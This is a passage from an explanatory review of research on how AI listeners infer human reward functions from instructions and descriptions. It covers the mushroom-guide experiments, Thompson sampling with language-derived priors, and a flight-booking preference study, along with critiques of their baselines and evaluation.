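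The inference assumes that the guide could easily have used either form and that her horizon determined her choice. If she gives instructions out of habit, or because they are quicker to say, the tourist will wrongly conclude that she is thinking only about the current patch. The tourist also assigns a probability of 5/6, before she speaks, to her looking beyond the current patch, because five of the six horizons are longer than 1.

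### Assuming the wrong horizon

Assuming a fixed horizon would be simpler. In the workshop version of the model, Sumers and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed horizon is wrong. Their simulated speaker had a horizon of 1 and could use both instructions and descriptions, while the pragmatic listener assumed a horizon between 1 and 10. They compared the pragmatic listener's average reward in later patches with a literal listener's, over all 84 starting patches.

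Pragmatic inference helped when the listener was given the speaker's true horizon, and it helped most with short-horizon speakers, who were not trying to convey general preferences. When the listener assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had, it inferred general preferences from remarks about a single patch and did worse than the literal listener.

In the small patch, for example, a guide who cares only about redness and has a horizon of 1 will say "spotted is +2" about a third of the time, because saying so gets the tourist to the right mushroom today. A listener who hears this and assumes a horizon of 4 gives her real weights, (0, 2), a probability of about 0.001. If he treats the horizon as unknown, he gives them 0.14.

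Part of the loss in the workshop simulations may come from a second error. The workshop version does not divide utility by H, so a listener who assumes a horizon of 10 also in effect raises β from 10 to 100. He then overestimates how well the speaker chooses her words, in addition to misjudging what she is trying to achieve. The simulations do not separate the two errors.

Assuming too short a horizon is a milder mistake, because the listener then treats each utterance as a comment on the current patch and generalises cautiously. In the small patch, he would learn nothing about the weights.

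In the workshop simulations, the listener that infers the horizon did no worse than the literal listener, but its conclusions about the reward were more conservative. Similarly, in the small patch it gives (2, 0) a probability of 0.55 rather than 0.71.

### What the calculation costs

For each candidate set of weights, the listener has to score every utterance the speaker could have chosen. With 15,625 candidates and 39 utterances (nine instructions and 30 descriptions), that means computing 609,375 utilities for one remark in one patch. A laptop can manage that, but each additional feature with five values multiplies the number of candidates by five, and speakers of ordinary English aren't limited to 39 sentences.

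The listener has to score every utterance the speaker could have chosen, not only the one he heard. In the small patch with H at 4, the instruction has a utility of 1.25 under all three candidates, so that utility alone would leave his beliefs at one third each. They moved to 0.08, 0.83 and 0.08 because the utilities of the other utterances differ between candidates, and those utilities affect the result only through the total he divides by.

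This total causes the same difficulty in inverse reward design, where the alternatives are all the reward functions the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem, because the robot must work out how it would have behaved under that reward function. Statisticians call such problems "doubly intractable" because they involve a hard sum over the possible true rewards and, inside it, another over the alternatives. Standard sampling methods cancel the outer sum but not the inner one, which changes with each candidate reward. According to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), earlier work on learning rewards from behaviour has either ignored the inner sum, estimated it from a sample, or replaced it with the reward of the best available option.

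Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two methods. One is sampling, and the other sums over the robot's possible courses of action instead of over reward functions. With the second method, the robot treats the designer's stated reward as equivalent to about β demonstrations of the behaviour that this reward produces, where β is larger when the robot assumes she is a more reliable designer.

For language, the usual shortcut is to compare the utterance with a manageable set of alternatives. In their flight-booking model, Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of all the distinct utterances in their training data that had fewer than eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and no digits. Their listener could therefore compare "the JetBlue one" with other short requests, but not with "the $64 one" or a full account of the traveller's preferences. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic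 reasoning* (2020) describes a more flexible method, in which a simple speaker model generates a sample of plausible utterances for the situation and the pragmatic calculation is done exactly over that sample. However, the sample may leave out the alternative that matters.

A machine can also limit the alternatives by asking a question. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer picks from a small menu of reward functions, so the sum covers only those functions. The system also stores the behaviour each function produces and reuses it when scoring different candidates for the true reward.

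Comparing an utterance with its alternatives seems worthwhile even when the comparison is approximate. Accuracy at picking the traveller's best flight from new sets of three fell from 59.1 to 53.6 percent when Lin and colleagues scored reward functions against an utterance directly, without working out how likely the speaker was to choose that utterance over others.

The sum over reward functions also has to be approximated, and Lin and colleagues do this with importance sampling. The program draws a batch of candidate reward weights from a distribution that is easy to sample, scores each one by how well it explains the utterance, and treats the scored batch as the posterior. This works well when many of the draws explain the utterance about equally well. If only one or two explain it well, the estimate depends mostly on those and can vary widely between batches.

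A third option is to do the slow calculation in advance. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, worked on systems that guess which program a user wants from a few examples. The computation needed for exact inference grows with the square of the number of programs times the number of possible examples. They ran the exact listener offline on simulated conversations and compressed the results into one ranking of all programs. At run time, their system returned the highest-ranked program that fitted the examples, more than 100 times faster than exact inference. They proved that one ranking can reproduce the exact listener's top choices when the user gives a single example. With several examples, the exact listener may rank program A above B after one set and B above A after another, which no fixed ranking can reproduce. A reward listener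 has a similar problem even with one utterance, because what the words imply depends on the patch or the flights in view.

### Adding trial and error

The tourist can also learn from the mushrooms he picks, and what the guide said can give him a starting point. Sumers and colleagues combine the two sources with Thompson sampling, a standard method for deciding when to try something new and when to stick with what has worked. At each patch, the tourist draws one set of weights at random from his current beliefs, picks the mushroom that would be best if those weights were true, and updates his beliefs with the reward he receives. While he is unsure about solid mushrooms, some draws will give "solid" a high value and he will try one. As evidence accumulates, the draws become more alike and he experiments less.

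Without any advice, their learner starts from a wide Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the weights, centred on zero. Rewards arrive with some random noise, and each one updates the Gaussian by Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula. The posterior from the guide's utterance is a list of 15,625 probabilities, which does not fit that formula, so Sumers and colleagues bring it in at the moment of choice. The learner draws at least 100 sets of weights from the Gaussian, rounds them to whole numbers, and picks one of them with probability proportional to L₁(w | s, u). In effect, the chance of acting on a given set of weights is

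P(w) ∝ G(w) × L₁(w | s, u)

where G is the Gaussian after all the rewards so far. The advice has the most influence at the start, when the Gaussian is wide, and less as G narrows around what the learner has tasted. The 100 draws cover under 1 percent of the candidates, so the advice is also applied most roughly at the start.

Literal interpretation is harder to combine with learning by trial and error. If the guide says "take the solid green one", a literal tourist takes it whenever it is there, even after he has learned that spotted green mushrooms are better. A pragmatic tourist treats the instruction as evidence about the weights, so enough contrary experience can outweigh it.

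How much harm does bad advice do? Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit for Thompson sampling. Over T picks, starting from the wrong prior costs at most

2 × T² × TV × B

in total expected reward. B is the largest possible gap between the best and worst options, and TV (total variation) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any one event. Since T picks can never lose more than T × B, the limit is useful only when TV is below 1/(2T), or 0.05 for ten picks. In the small patch, a tourist who assumes a horizon of 4 when it is really 1 has beliefs that differ from the correct ones by 0.38 on this measure after "spotted is +2". The theorem therefore gives him no protection beyond the first pick. This doesn't mean that he will do badly, because the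 limit covers the worst case and in the mushroom world a few tastes can reveal a lot.

The size of the error in the prior matters less than whether the prior nearly excludes the truth. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a case with two actions and two possible reward models. When the true model starts with a small probability p, the worst-case loss over T rounds grows in proportion to √(T/p), so a prior that makes the truth 100 times less likely can make the loss ten times larger. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that if the prior makes it very unlikely that the best action is best, the learner rarely tries that action and so rarely gets the evidence that would correct the error.

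*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives a bound with a separate penalty for a wrong prior. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true prior to the assumed one, which is infinite if the assumed prior gives zero probability to something that can happen. A literal listener who hears a false description gives the true weights zero probability, and no amount of evidence from mushrooms can then raise it. Sumers and colleagues therefore gave the contradicted weights a very small probability instead of zero when they combined literal descriptions with Thompson sampling.

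## Do pragmatic listeners beat literal ones when people choose the utterances?

In the simulations so far, the guide followed exactly the rule that the listener assumed. To test the listeners with real speakers, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to play the guide. The tourists were fictional, and participants never learned how their tourists had done. The researchers ran the listener models on the participants' utterances afterwards.

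Each participant advised 28 tourists. For each tourist, the screen showed a patch of three mushrooms and an itinerary with zero, one or three further patches that the participant could not see (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). The participant then picked "the most helpful utterance" from drop-down menus that offered nine instructions and 16 descriptions. Sumers and colleagues had removed the two neutral features (red and solid) and the value 0 from the original 30 descriptions, so that giving a description would not take much more effort than giving an instruction.

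Participants used the feature values they were given, not their own preferences. They learned the value of every feature during training, had to pass a quiz on those values, and could reopen the full table at any time. They were also told during training that tourists respond much as the literal listener does, which is an assumption of the speaker model.

After excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants and 2,772 utterances. Participants mostly gave instructions when the horizon was 1 and descriptions when it was longer, as the model predicts. Their choices changed a lot between horizons of 1 and 2 but only slightly between 2 and 4 (p = 0.04). The appendix reports that 93 of the 99 used both forms at least once, but the main text gives 96.

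### What each listener earned

The first measure is future reward, the average reward a listener earns per pick over all 84 patches after hearing one utterance. A listener who picks at random earns 0, and one who always takes the best mushroom earns 1.75. The second measure is regret, the total reward a listener misses by not always taking the best mushroom. To calculate it, Sumers and colleagues let each listener combine the utterance with its own trial and error over 25 picks, and repeated this five times for every utterance.

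| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No language, trial and error only | n/a | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

All four pragmatic listeners beat the literal one on both measures. The listener that infers the horizon earned 0.15 more per pick than the literal listener, a rise of nearly a fifth. The gains were largest when the speaker's horizon was 1, as in the earlier workshop simulations of Sumers and colleagues.

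The choice of utterance mattered more than the choice of listener. A literal listener would have earned 1.28 if every participant had said "green is +2". With the utterances participants chose, the best pragmatic listener earned only a little over half of the possible 1.75, so it only partly recovered the speakers' reward function. Most of the reduction in regret came from having any language at all. Taking the utterance literally reduced regret by 1.91 compared with trial and error alone, about 70 percent of the best pragmatic listener's reduction.

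Surprisingly, the listener that had to infer the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that was given it. Sumers and colleagues explain this by how participants departed from the theory. A participant with a horizon of 4 may still talk only about the visible patch, and a listener that infers the horizon from her words can allow for this. However, the difference is only 0.01, and it reverses for regret, where the listener given the horizon does best. Sumers and colleagues suggest that inferring the horizon leaves the listener with more uncertainty about the weights, which would lead it to experiment more.

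The significance tests also treat the 2,772 utterances as independent, although each participant produced 28 of them. In the worst case, one person's 28 utterances would be only as informative as one, and the t-statistics would shrink by a factor of about 5.3. The difference from the literal listener would still be significant, with t falling from 23.4 to 4.4. But t for the difference between the two best listeners would fall from 4.2 to 0.8, so it is uncertain which of them does better on future reward.

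Assuming a horizon of 4 for every speaker hurt performance only slightly, even though about two thirds of the utterances came from speakers with shorter horizons. Assuming a horizon of 1 hurt it much more. The workshop simulations had suggested the opposite, but all of their speakers had a horizon of 1.

### Instructions gained and descriptions lost

The average of 0.15 combines two opposite effects.

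| Utterance type | Number | Average change in future reward from pragmatic inference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Description | 1,569 | −0.07 |

More than half of the utterances were descriptions, and for these the tourist would on average have done better as a literal listener than as a pragmatic listener that infers the horizon. A mixed listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the experiment.

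Sumers and colleagues think the pragmatic listener lost because it allowed for exaggeration, while participants almost always gave the true value. Its speaker model, based only on reward, requires this allowance.

A small example shows how much information this allowance can discard. Suppose the patch holds one spotted mushroom and two others, and the guide has a horizon of 1. The tourist thinks spots are worth either +1 or +2 and every other feature is worth 0. The guide can say "spotted is +1" or "spotted is +2". With both β and β_L at 3, a reward-only guide would say "+1" with probability 0.44 if spots were worth +1, and with probability 0.37 if they were worth +2. A pragmatic tourist who hears "spotted is +1" therefore gives +1 a probability of only 0.54, and one who hears "spotted is +2" gives +2 a probability of 0.53. Even when a truthful guide states the exact weight, the tourist learns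 almost nothing about its size.

This probably explains only part of the loss. If the tourist took green to be worth 1.5 instead of 2 after hearing "green is +2", his future reward would fall from 1.28 to 1.25, a drop of less than half the average loss. After "spotted is +1", the same kind of error would help him, because a noisy tourist who overrates spots picks spotted mushrooms more reliably. The rest of the loss may come from stronger discounting of the colour values, or from wrong guesses about features the guide did not mention. Sumers and colleagues do not separate these causes. They propose adding a preference for truth to the speaker model but do not test the resulting listener on these utterances.

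### How truthful were the participants?

The design gave participants few ways to exaggerate. Of the 16 descriptions on the menu, four were true: green at +2, blue at −2, spotted at +1 and striped at −1. The colour values were already the most extreme available, so participants could overstate only the textures. They could not claim that a neutral feature had value, as in "solid is +2", because the menu omitted neutral features.

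Also, exaggeration helps only if tourists choose noisily, and the training pages did not mention noise. Speakers also have to work out that it helps, and Liu and colleagues cite psychological evidence that reasoning about helpfulness takes effort, because the speaker must predict what the listener will believe.

The attention checks may also have contributed. In eight extra trials, participants had to describe either spots or stripes and choose between −1 and +1. Sumers and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the true value in fewer than seven. Someone who wanted to exaggerate to help would still have passed, because +2 was not an option and the true value always led the tourist to a good mushroom. But the checks removed people who were careless about truth, and they may have led everyone else to think that the true value was the right answer.

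The experiment shows that people told the truth when they had little to gain by lying. A listener that assumed strict honesty would fit the mushroom guides well, but it could be misled by speakers with more to gain from a falsehood, such as those who traded truth for relevance in later work by Sumers and colleagues.

### Is the literal listener a fair opponent for instructions?

All of the net gain came from instructions, where the literal listener is very weak. By definition, the literal listener learns nothing about features from an instruction, so it has to guess in the two thirds of patches that lack the named mushroom.

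A much simpler inference than the pragmatic one would also help in those patches. Suppose a tourist gives one point to each of the named mushroom's two features and zero to every other feature, and chooses with the same noisy rule as the other listeners. He has no model of the speaker, and he ignores the rest of the patch, the horizon and the other things she could have said. His future reward, averaged over all 84 patches, would be as follows.

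| Mushroom named | Its value | Literal listener | Tourist who credits the two features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted green | +3 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| Solid green | +2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Spotted red or striped green | +1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Sumers and colleagues report that 57 percent of the instructions named a "sub-optimal" mushroom. By this they seem to mean any kind other than spotted green, even if it was the best one in view. Only a third of the patches contain a spotted green mushroom, so the figure doesn't show that participants chose badly. The simple rule would gain 0.53 on each of the other 43 percent. Nearly all of the 57 percent named a mushroom worth +1 or +2, where the rule would gain 0.18 or 0.35. Its average gain would therefore be between 0.33 and 0.43, depending on the mix. The full pragmatic listener gained 0.42.

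On this estimate, the simple rule captures at least three quarters of the gain on instructions and possibly all of it. One point per feature is an arbitrary choice, and two points would raise the average gain to about 0.40 to 0.52. The estimate comes from published summary figures, and a proper test would run the rule on each of the 1,203 instructions. But the estimate suggests that the main improvement came from treating an instruction as evidence about features. Reasoning about why the guide chose an instruction over a description may have added little.

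*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) had already studied a more principled alternative. It compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as noisy evidence of what the person wants. The modeled person usually orders the action that is best now but sometimes errs, and she doesn't try to teach the robot. The second robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate her reward weights from all her orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

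Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot never does worse on average than the obedient one if its model of the person is correct and it acts on the average of its posterior beliefs. This holds because the robot can always follow the order, and it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected reward. The two robots do equally well only if the person gives perfect orders. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, a robot using a simpler estimate (the weights that made the orders most likely) also outperformed the obedient robot, and it obeyed less often as it learned more.

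A listener that draws inferences from orders can therefore beat one that merely obeys them, without any theory of pragmatics. Comparing against this method would have shown how much the speaker's choice between instructions and descriptions adds. Sumers and colleagues cite the earlier work and acknowledge that following instructions more flexibly could avoid some of the literal listener's problems, but they did not include a listener that does so.

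The closest thing in their experiment is the pragmatic listener that assumes a horizon of 1. When the guide's horizon is 1, the utility of naming a mushroom in the patch is that mushroom's reward, so her choice among the visible mushrooms follows the same kind of rule as Milli and colleagues' orders. This listener earned 0.83, only slightly more than the literal listener's 0.79. That figure covers descriptions as well as instructions, so the small gain is weak evidence that simple inference recovers little. A listener that assumes a horizon of 1 treats "green is +2" as advice about the visible patch, but most people who gave descriptions were thinking further ahead. It may have gained a good deal on instructions and lost most of that on descriptions. The paper splits the results by utterance type only for the listener that infers the horizon.

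Weak baselines have made pragmatic models look too good before. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) revisited the reference game in which Frank and Goodman's model had closely predicted people's bets. They compared the Rational Speech Acts model with a literal listener that also used how likely each object was to be the target before anyone spoke. Across three experiments, the pragmatic model fitted listeners' responses well, but no better than this baseline. They found only modest evidence that listeners in such games reason pragmatically, and only in very limited circumstances.

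Sikos and colleagues studied how people listen, whereas the mushroom experiment tests which program earns more. A machine could benefit from pragmatic inference even if people rarely use it. But in either case, a good score for the pragmatic model means little until researchers compare it with a simpler model that uses the same obvious information.

### Tuning on the same utterances

Sumers and colleagues also tuned the pragmatic listeners on the same 2,772 utterances they used to evaluate them, trying whole-number values of β from 1 to 10 and choosing 3. This tends to make the pragmatic listeners look better than they would on speakers whose data played no part in the choice.

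The choice of β has little effect on the main comparison. Across the whole range of β, the listener that knows the horizon earned between 0.87 and 0.93 and the one that infers it earned between 0.85 and 0.94, always more than the literal listener's 0.79. The ranking of these two pragmatic listeners does change with β. The one that knows the horizon did better at β = 1, they were about equal at β = 2, and the one that infers it was slightly ahead from β = 3 upwards. The fixed-horizon listeners used β = 3, which was chosen to suit the two listeners above, so they might have done a little better with values of their own.

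The menus gave the pragmatic listener a larger advantage. It had access to all 25 utterances that the participant could have chosen and to what each would mean to a literal tourist. With ordinary speech, it would have to estimate both.

The experiment also tests only part of what a preference learner has to do. Participants translated values from a table into utterances, but someone booking a flight has no table and may not know how much more she would pay for her favourite airline. All 2,772 utterances also came from participants with the same pattern of reward weights: one good colour, one equally bad colour, and two textures that mattered half as much. Only the particular colours and textures varied. A different pattern, such as one strong dislike and no other preferences, might have changed the ranking of the listeners.

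## Does the method work on free-form human language?

Researchers have also tested listeners on messages that people typed freely instead of choosing from a menu. They used two games, one about collecting coloured shapes and the other about booking flights.

### Turning comments into weights

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game with a simulated robot. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer the robot and collect objects without knowing their values. The teacher, who could see the values, then typed any comments she liked. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large that value was. Each pair played ten levels, with new objects in each.

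The researchers sorted the comments into three forms. Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", is about what the learner just did. Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", is about what the learner should have done. Descriptive feedback, such as "The light-blue squares are high valued", is about the objects themselves.

Their literal listener assumes that the tone of a comment reflects the value of whatever the comment is about:

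sentiment = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₉w₉ + noise

There is one weight for each of the nine combinations of colour and shape. The sentiment is a score from an off-the-shelf program that rates how positive a text sounds, scaled to run from −30 to +30. The numbers f give each kind of object's share of what the comment refers to, and they add up to 1. For evaluative feedback, they are the shares among the objects the learner has just collected; for imperative feedback, among the objects in the corner he should have visited; and for descriptive feedback, among the kinds of object the teacher mentions. The researchers trained a classifier on 685 hand-labelled comments to identify the form of feedback. Bayesian linear regression then estimates the weights, starting from a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, with a noise variance of 0.5.

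"The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13 and refers to one kind of object, so the weight of light-blue squares moves from 0 to 13 × 25/25.5, or about 12.7. Praise is harder to interpret. Suppose the learner has collected four pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher types "Keep it up excellent" (+17). The regression raises the weight of pink squares to 19.4 and that of yellow circles to 4.9. If the yellow circle actually lost points, the learner needs later comments to correct the mistake.

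A second listener, which Sumers and colleagues call pragmatic, adds two rules of thumb based on Grice's maxims. It treats a comment with no detectable sentiment, such as "pink circles", as mildly positive. After every comment, it also lowers the weights of everything the comment did not refer to, assuming that teachers mention the features worth having. This listener is pragmatic only in a loose sense, because neither rule models how the teacher chooses among utterances. A third listener is a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly.

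The researchers then recruited 148 new people and paired each with one of the three programs. They also ran the programs on recorded comments from the human games. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Recorded comments | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | n/a | 44.3 |

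With live teachers, the pragmatic listener nearly matched human learners and did significantly better than the literal listener. The comparison with humans is rough because human learners could see their running score, which gave them some information about the values, but they also had to steer under time pressure. The programs just chose the best set of objects according to their beliefs.

The two rules of thumb helped most with descriptive feedback. When Sumers and colleagues gave the listeners only descriptive comments from many teachers, the pragmatic listener scored 58.2 on new levels, compared with 40.6 for the literal listener. The neural network scored 53.2, but it misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

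Only 6 percent of the human games contained imperative feedback, while 34 percent contained descriptive feedback and 63 percent contained evaluative feedback. Sumers and colleagues think imperatives were rare because the best route is hard to put into words. The horizon may also explain it, since the teacher comments after the learner has finished a level. Her feedback can only help him on later levels, where advice about a particular corner is useless.

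This experiment shows that a program can recover useful reward weights from unrestricted typed text. It does not test whether inverting a speaker model helps, because none of the three listeners has one.

### A speaker with two aims

The flight-booking listener of Lin and colleagues does have a speaker model. They assume that a traveller's words can do two jobs. The words can name the flight she wants now, or they can describe her reward function so that the agent will choose well later. For a set of flights s, the probability that she says u is

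P(u | w, s) = α × P_name(u | w, s) + (1 − α) × P_describe(u | w)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how nearsighted she is. The naming part works in two steps:

P_name(u | w, s) = Σ P(a | w, s) × P(u | a, s), summing over the flights a in s

P(a | w, s) is the probability that she has flight a in mind. Lin and colleagues assume she always means the flight with the highest reward. P(u | a, s) is the probability that she uses u to refer to that flight, and it is higher for utterances that would lead an ordinary instruction-following program to pick a. The describing part doesn't depend on which flights are available.

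In the earlier JetBlue example, the best flight was both JetBlue and cheap, and the traveller could say "the JetBlue one" or "the cheap one". Both phrases pick out the flight equally well, so P_name is 0.5 for each, whatever her weights are. P_describe follows the earlier rule, which gave "the JetBlue one" a probability of 0.88, 0.12 or 0.50 depending on the weights. With α at 0.5, the two parts average to 0.69, 0.31 and 0.50. Dividing these by their sum gives the posterior.

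| Weights (JetBlue, cheap) | Naming only (α = 1) | Both (α = 0.5) | Describing only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| (0, 2) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The mixture makes the listener more cautious, because the speaker may have said "JetBlue" only to identify the flight. However large β is in the describing rule, the naming part contributes 0.25 to the probability of the phrase under every weighting, so the posterior for (0, 2) cannot fall below 1/6 after one utterance.

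Suppose the next choice is between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap flight on another airline, and she says "the JetBlue one" again. A listener with α = 1 learned nothing from the first booking but can now rule out (0, 2), since a traveller with those weights would have wanted the other flight. Its posterior becomes 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The listener with α = 0.5 reaches 0.71, 0.02 and 0.27.

The mushroom guide instead added present and future utility, so she favoured utterances that did fairly well on both. The traveller here behaves as if she tossed a coin before speaking and then pursued one aim, so an utterance that both names and describes gets no special advantage. But the two parts are separate, so a program can learn each from data.

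Even with α set at 0.5, the two parts can differ in influence depending on the utterance. If the traveller says "the $64 one", P_describe is tiny under every set of weights, so the naming part determines what the listener infers. If she says that she can't stand Delta, and this does little to single out a flight, the describing part dominates. The mixture therefore adjusts somewhat to each utterance, provided the program's estimates of the two probabilities are on a comparable scale.

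### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues collected data by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One worker played a customer and the other an assistant. Only the customer saw the reward function, which had eight weights, each drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the eight features as arrival time before the meeting, price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and whether the airline was American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest.

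In the first of six rounds, the customer saw three flights and typed a message about the one she wanted. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could guess her favourite or ask for another message. A correct guess earned both players 25 points, a wrong one lost them 100, and asking for another message lost them 20. The instructions told customers to hope that the assistant would learn what they liked and eventually book without their help. Both the scoring and the instructions encouraged customers to think beyond the current round.

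The resulting dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games. Some utterances, like "i like the flight that is $64", identify one flight, and some list most of the customer's preferences. Many do something in between. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and also suggests that the customer dislikes long stops, but it doesn't indicate how much she would pay to avoid them.

### How the program learns the two parts

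The program must determine which flight an utterance refers to and which utterances fit a given set of reward weights. Lin and colleagues trained a neural model for each task using BERT, a language model that turns text into a list of numbers.

The base listener uses a small neural network to turn each flight's eight features into a second list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. A higher score means the utterance fits the flight better. The listener exponentiates the three flights' scores and divides each result by their sum to get the probability that the speaker means that flight. On the evaluation utterances, it picked the right flight 74 percent of the time.

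The base speaker does the same with reward weights in place of flights, but it divides by a total over utterances:

P_describe(u | w) = exp(score(w, u)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(score(w, u′)), summing over all alternatives u′

At evaluation, the alternatives are short messages from the training data. In training, they are the other messages in the batch, plus up to four copies of the real message with one feature swapped for another, for example "southwest" for "jetblue". These copies make the model learn which airline goes with which weights.

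Training the base speaker is difficult because many messages mainly name a flight, and these can't be predicted from the customer's weights alone. Lin and colleagues therefore trained it together with a third model, which predicts messages from the chosen flight. The training procedure assumes that each message either names a flight or describes the customer's preferences, and estimates the probability of each. Messages that are more likely to be descriptions then have more influence on the base speaker. The final listener does not use the third model.

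Dividing by Z(w) lets this listener account for what else the speaker could have said. Suppose one traveller cares only about flying JetBlue, and another cares equally about JetBlue, price and stops. "The JetBlue one" scores 2 for both. "The cheap one" and "the one with fewest stops" each score 0 for the first traveller and 2 for the second. The first traveller therefore says "the JetBlue one" with probability 0.79, and the second with probability 0.33. If both travellers were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears that phrase gives the first a probability of 0.70. Without the division, the listener would give each a probability of 0.50.

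### What the flight listener achieved

The main measure is held-out accuracy. After each message, the listener estimates the customer's weights by averaging over its posterior. Lin and colleagues then generate 1,000 random sets of three flights and count how often the flight that is best under the estimate is also best under the true weights. Random guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Listener | Held-out accuracy (percent) |
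|---|---|
| Action-only (α = 1) | 52.8 |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 57.8 |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1 |
| Oracle that switches between action-only and reward-only | 62.9 |

A listener given the exact values of three randomly chosen weights, and no information about the customer's other five, would score 60.2 percent. A listener given only two would score 51.5 percent. The full listener therefore does about as well as one given three of the eight weights.

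The action-only listener represents an older approach, in which a program works out what action a person is asking for and then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would explain it. The full listener beats it by 6.3 percentage points, which is clear evidence that the older approach discards useful information. Most of this advantage comes from reading the words as a description of the reward, since the reward-only listener already beats the action-only listener by 5.0 points. Adding the evidence from actions gains another 1.3 points, which is small but statistically significant.

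These figures don't show that pragmatic reasoning is responsible. A customer who types that she would never fly Delta has stated a preference outright, so a listener can learn it without reasoning about why she chose those words.

Descriptions matter most early in a game, when the listener has seen few messages, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first and one chosen flight is compatible with many sets of weights. Later messages often repeat the same few preferences, while each new set of flights gives new evidence about all eight features. As messages accumulate, the full listener's lead over the action-only listener generally shrinks, and its lead over the reward-only listener generally grows. The second trend rests on little data. The full listener is significantly better than the reward-only one only after five or more messages, and Lin and colleagues had to pool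 the cases with five and six messages because there were fewer than 25 of each.

The two listeners also suit different messages. The reward-only listener did much better on long lists of likes and dislikes. The action-only listener had its largest advantage on "the cheaper the better", even though the phrase sounds like a general statement of preference. The phrase mentions only one feature, but the flight it picks out also carries information about the other seven.

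The switching oracle shows how much the listener could gain from using the right kind of evidence in each round. It uses whichever of the two listeners has the higher held-out accuracy in that round, and it beats the full listener by 3.8 points. A real program could not choose this way because it would need the customer's true weights. Lin and colleagues explain that the choice is difficult because someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a cheap flight that happens to be JetBlue.

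Errors in understanding the request also reduce accuracy. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds in which the base listener had picked the wrong flight, the full listener's lead over the reward-only listener after six messages rose from 2 points to 6. A booking site could avoid many of these errors by letting customers click on the flight they want as well as describe it.

### How much does modelling the speaker add?

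In an appendix to the same paper, Lin and colleagues tested two listeners that skip the comparison with other utterances. The first kept the trained base speaker but left out the division by Z(w), and its accuracy was the 53.6 percent mentioned earlier. For the second, they trained a new model to predict the weights from the utterance, and it scored 52.7 percent.

It is unclear which pragmatic listener these two versions should be compared with. The text compares them with the reward-only listener, but the top row of the table is labelled as the full listener, with an accuracy of 59.1 percent. If the two versions use only the words, as the text implies, then part of their deficit against the full listener comes from ignoring actions, and the fair comparison would be with the reward-only listener's 57.8 percent. Modelling the speaker would then add 4.2 or 5.1 points, instead of the 5.5 or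 6.4 implied by the table.

The version without the division is also at a disadvantage because it compares scores across different sets of weights, and nothing in training makes those scores comparable. Training depends only on the differences between utterances' scores under the same weights. Adding the same amount to every score for one set of weights rescales Z(w) and leaves every probability unchanged. This version's 53.6 percent may therefore reflect the use of a model for a purpose it was not trained for more than it reflects the value of considering alternatives.

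The retrained version doesn't have this problem and did no better, which is the paper's best evidence that modelling the speaker helps with free-form language. However, this is a single comparison between models trained on a small dataset. There are 390,625 possible sets of weights and only 722 games outside the evaluation set, so learning to predict weights directly may require more data than learning which messages suit which weights.

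### Limits of the test

Lin and colleagues evaluated the method on the 91 highest-scoring games, about 11 percent of the total, because those players had communicated most effectively. The accuracy figures therefore apply to speakers who were unusually clear, or at least understood by their partners. The choice may also have favoured the reward-only listener. Pairs scored well when the assistant could guess correctly in later rounds without help, which is easier if the customer has described her general preferences early on. A random sample would probably contain more messages that only named a flight, and the action-only listener might do better on those.

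High-scoring games also tend to contain little language, since every request for another message lowered the score. This may be one reason so few cases had five or six messages.

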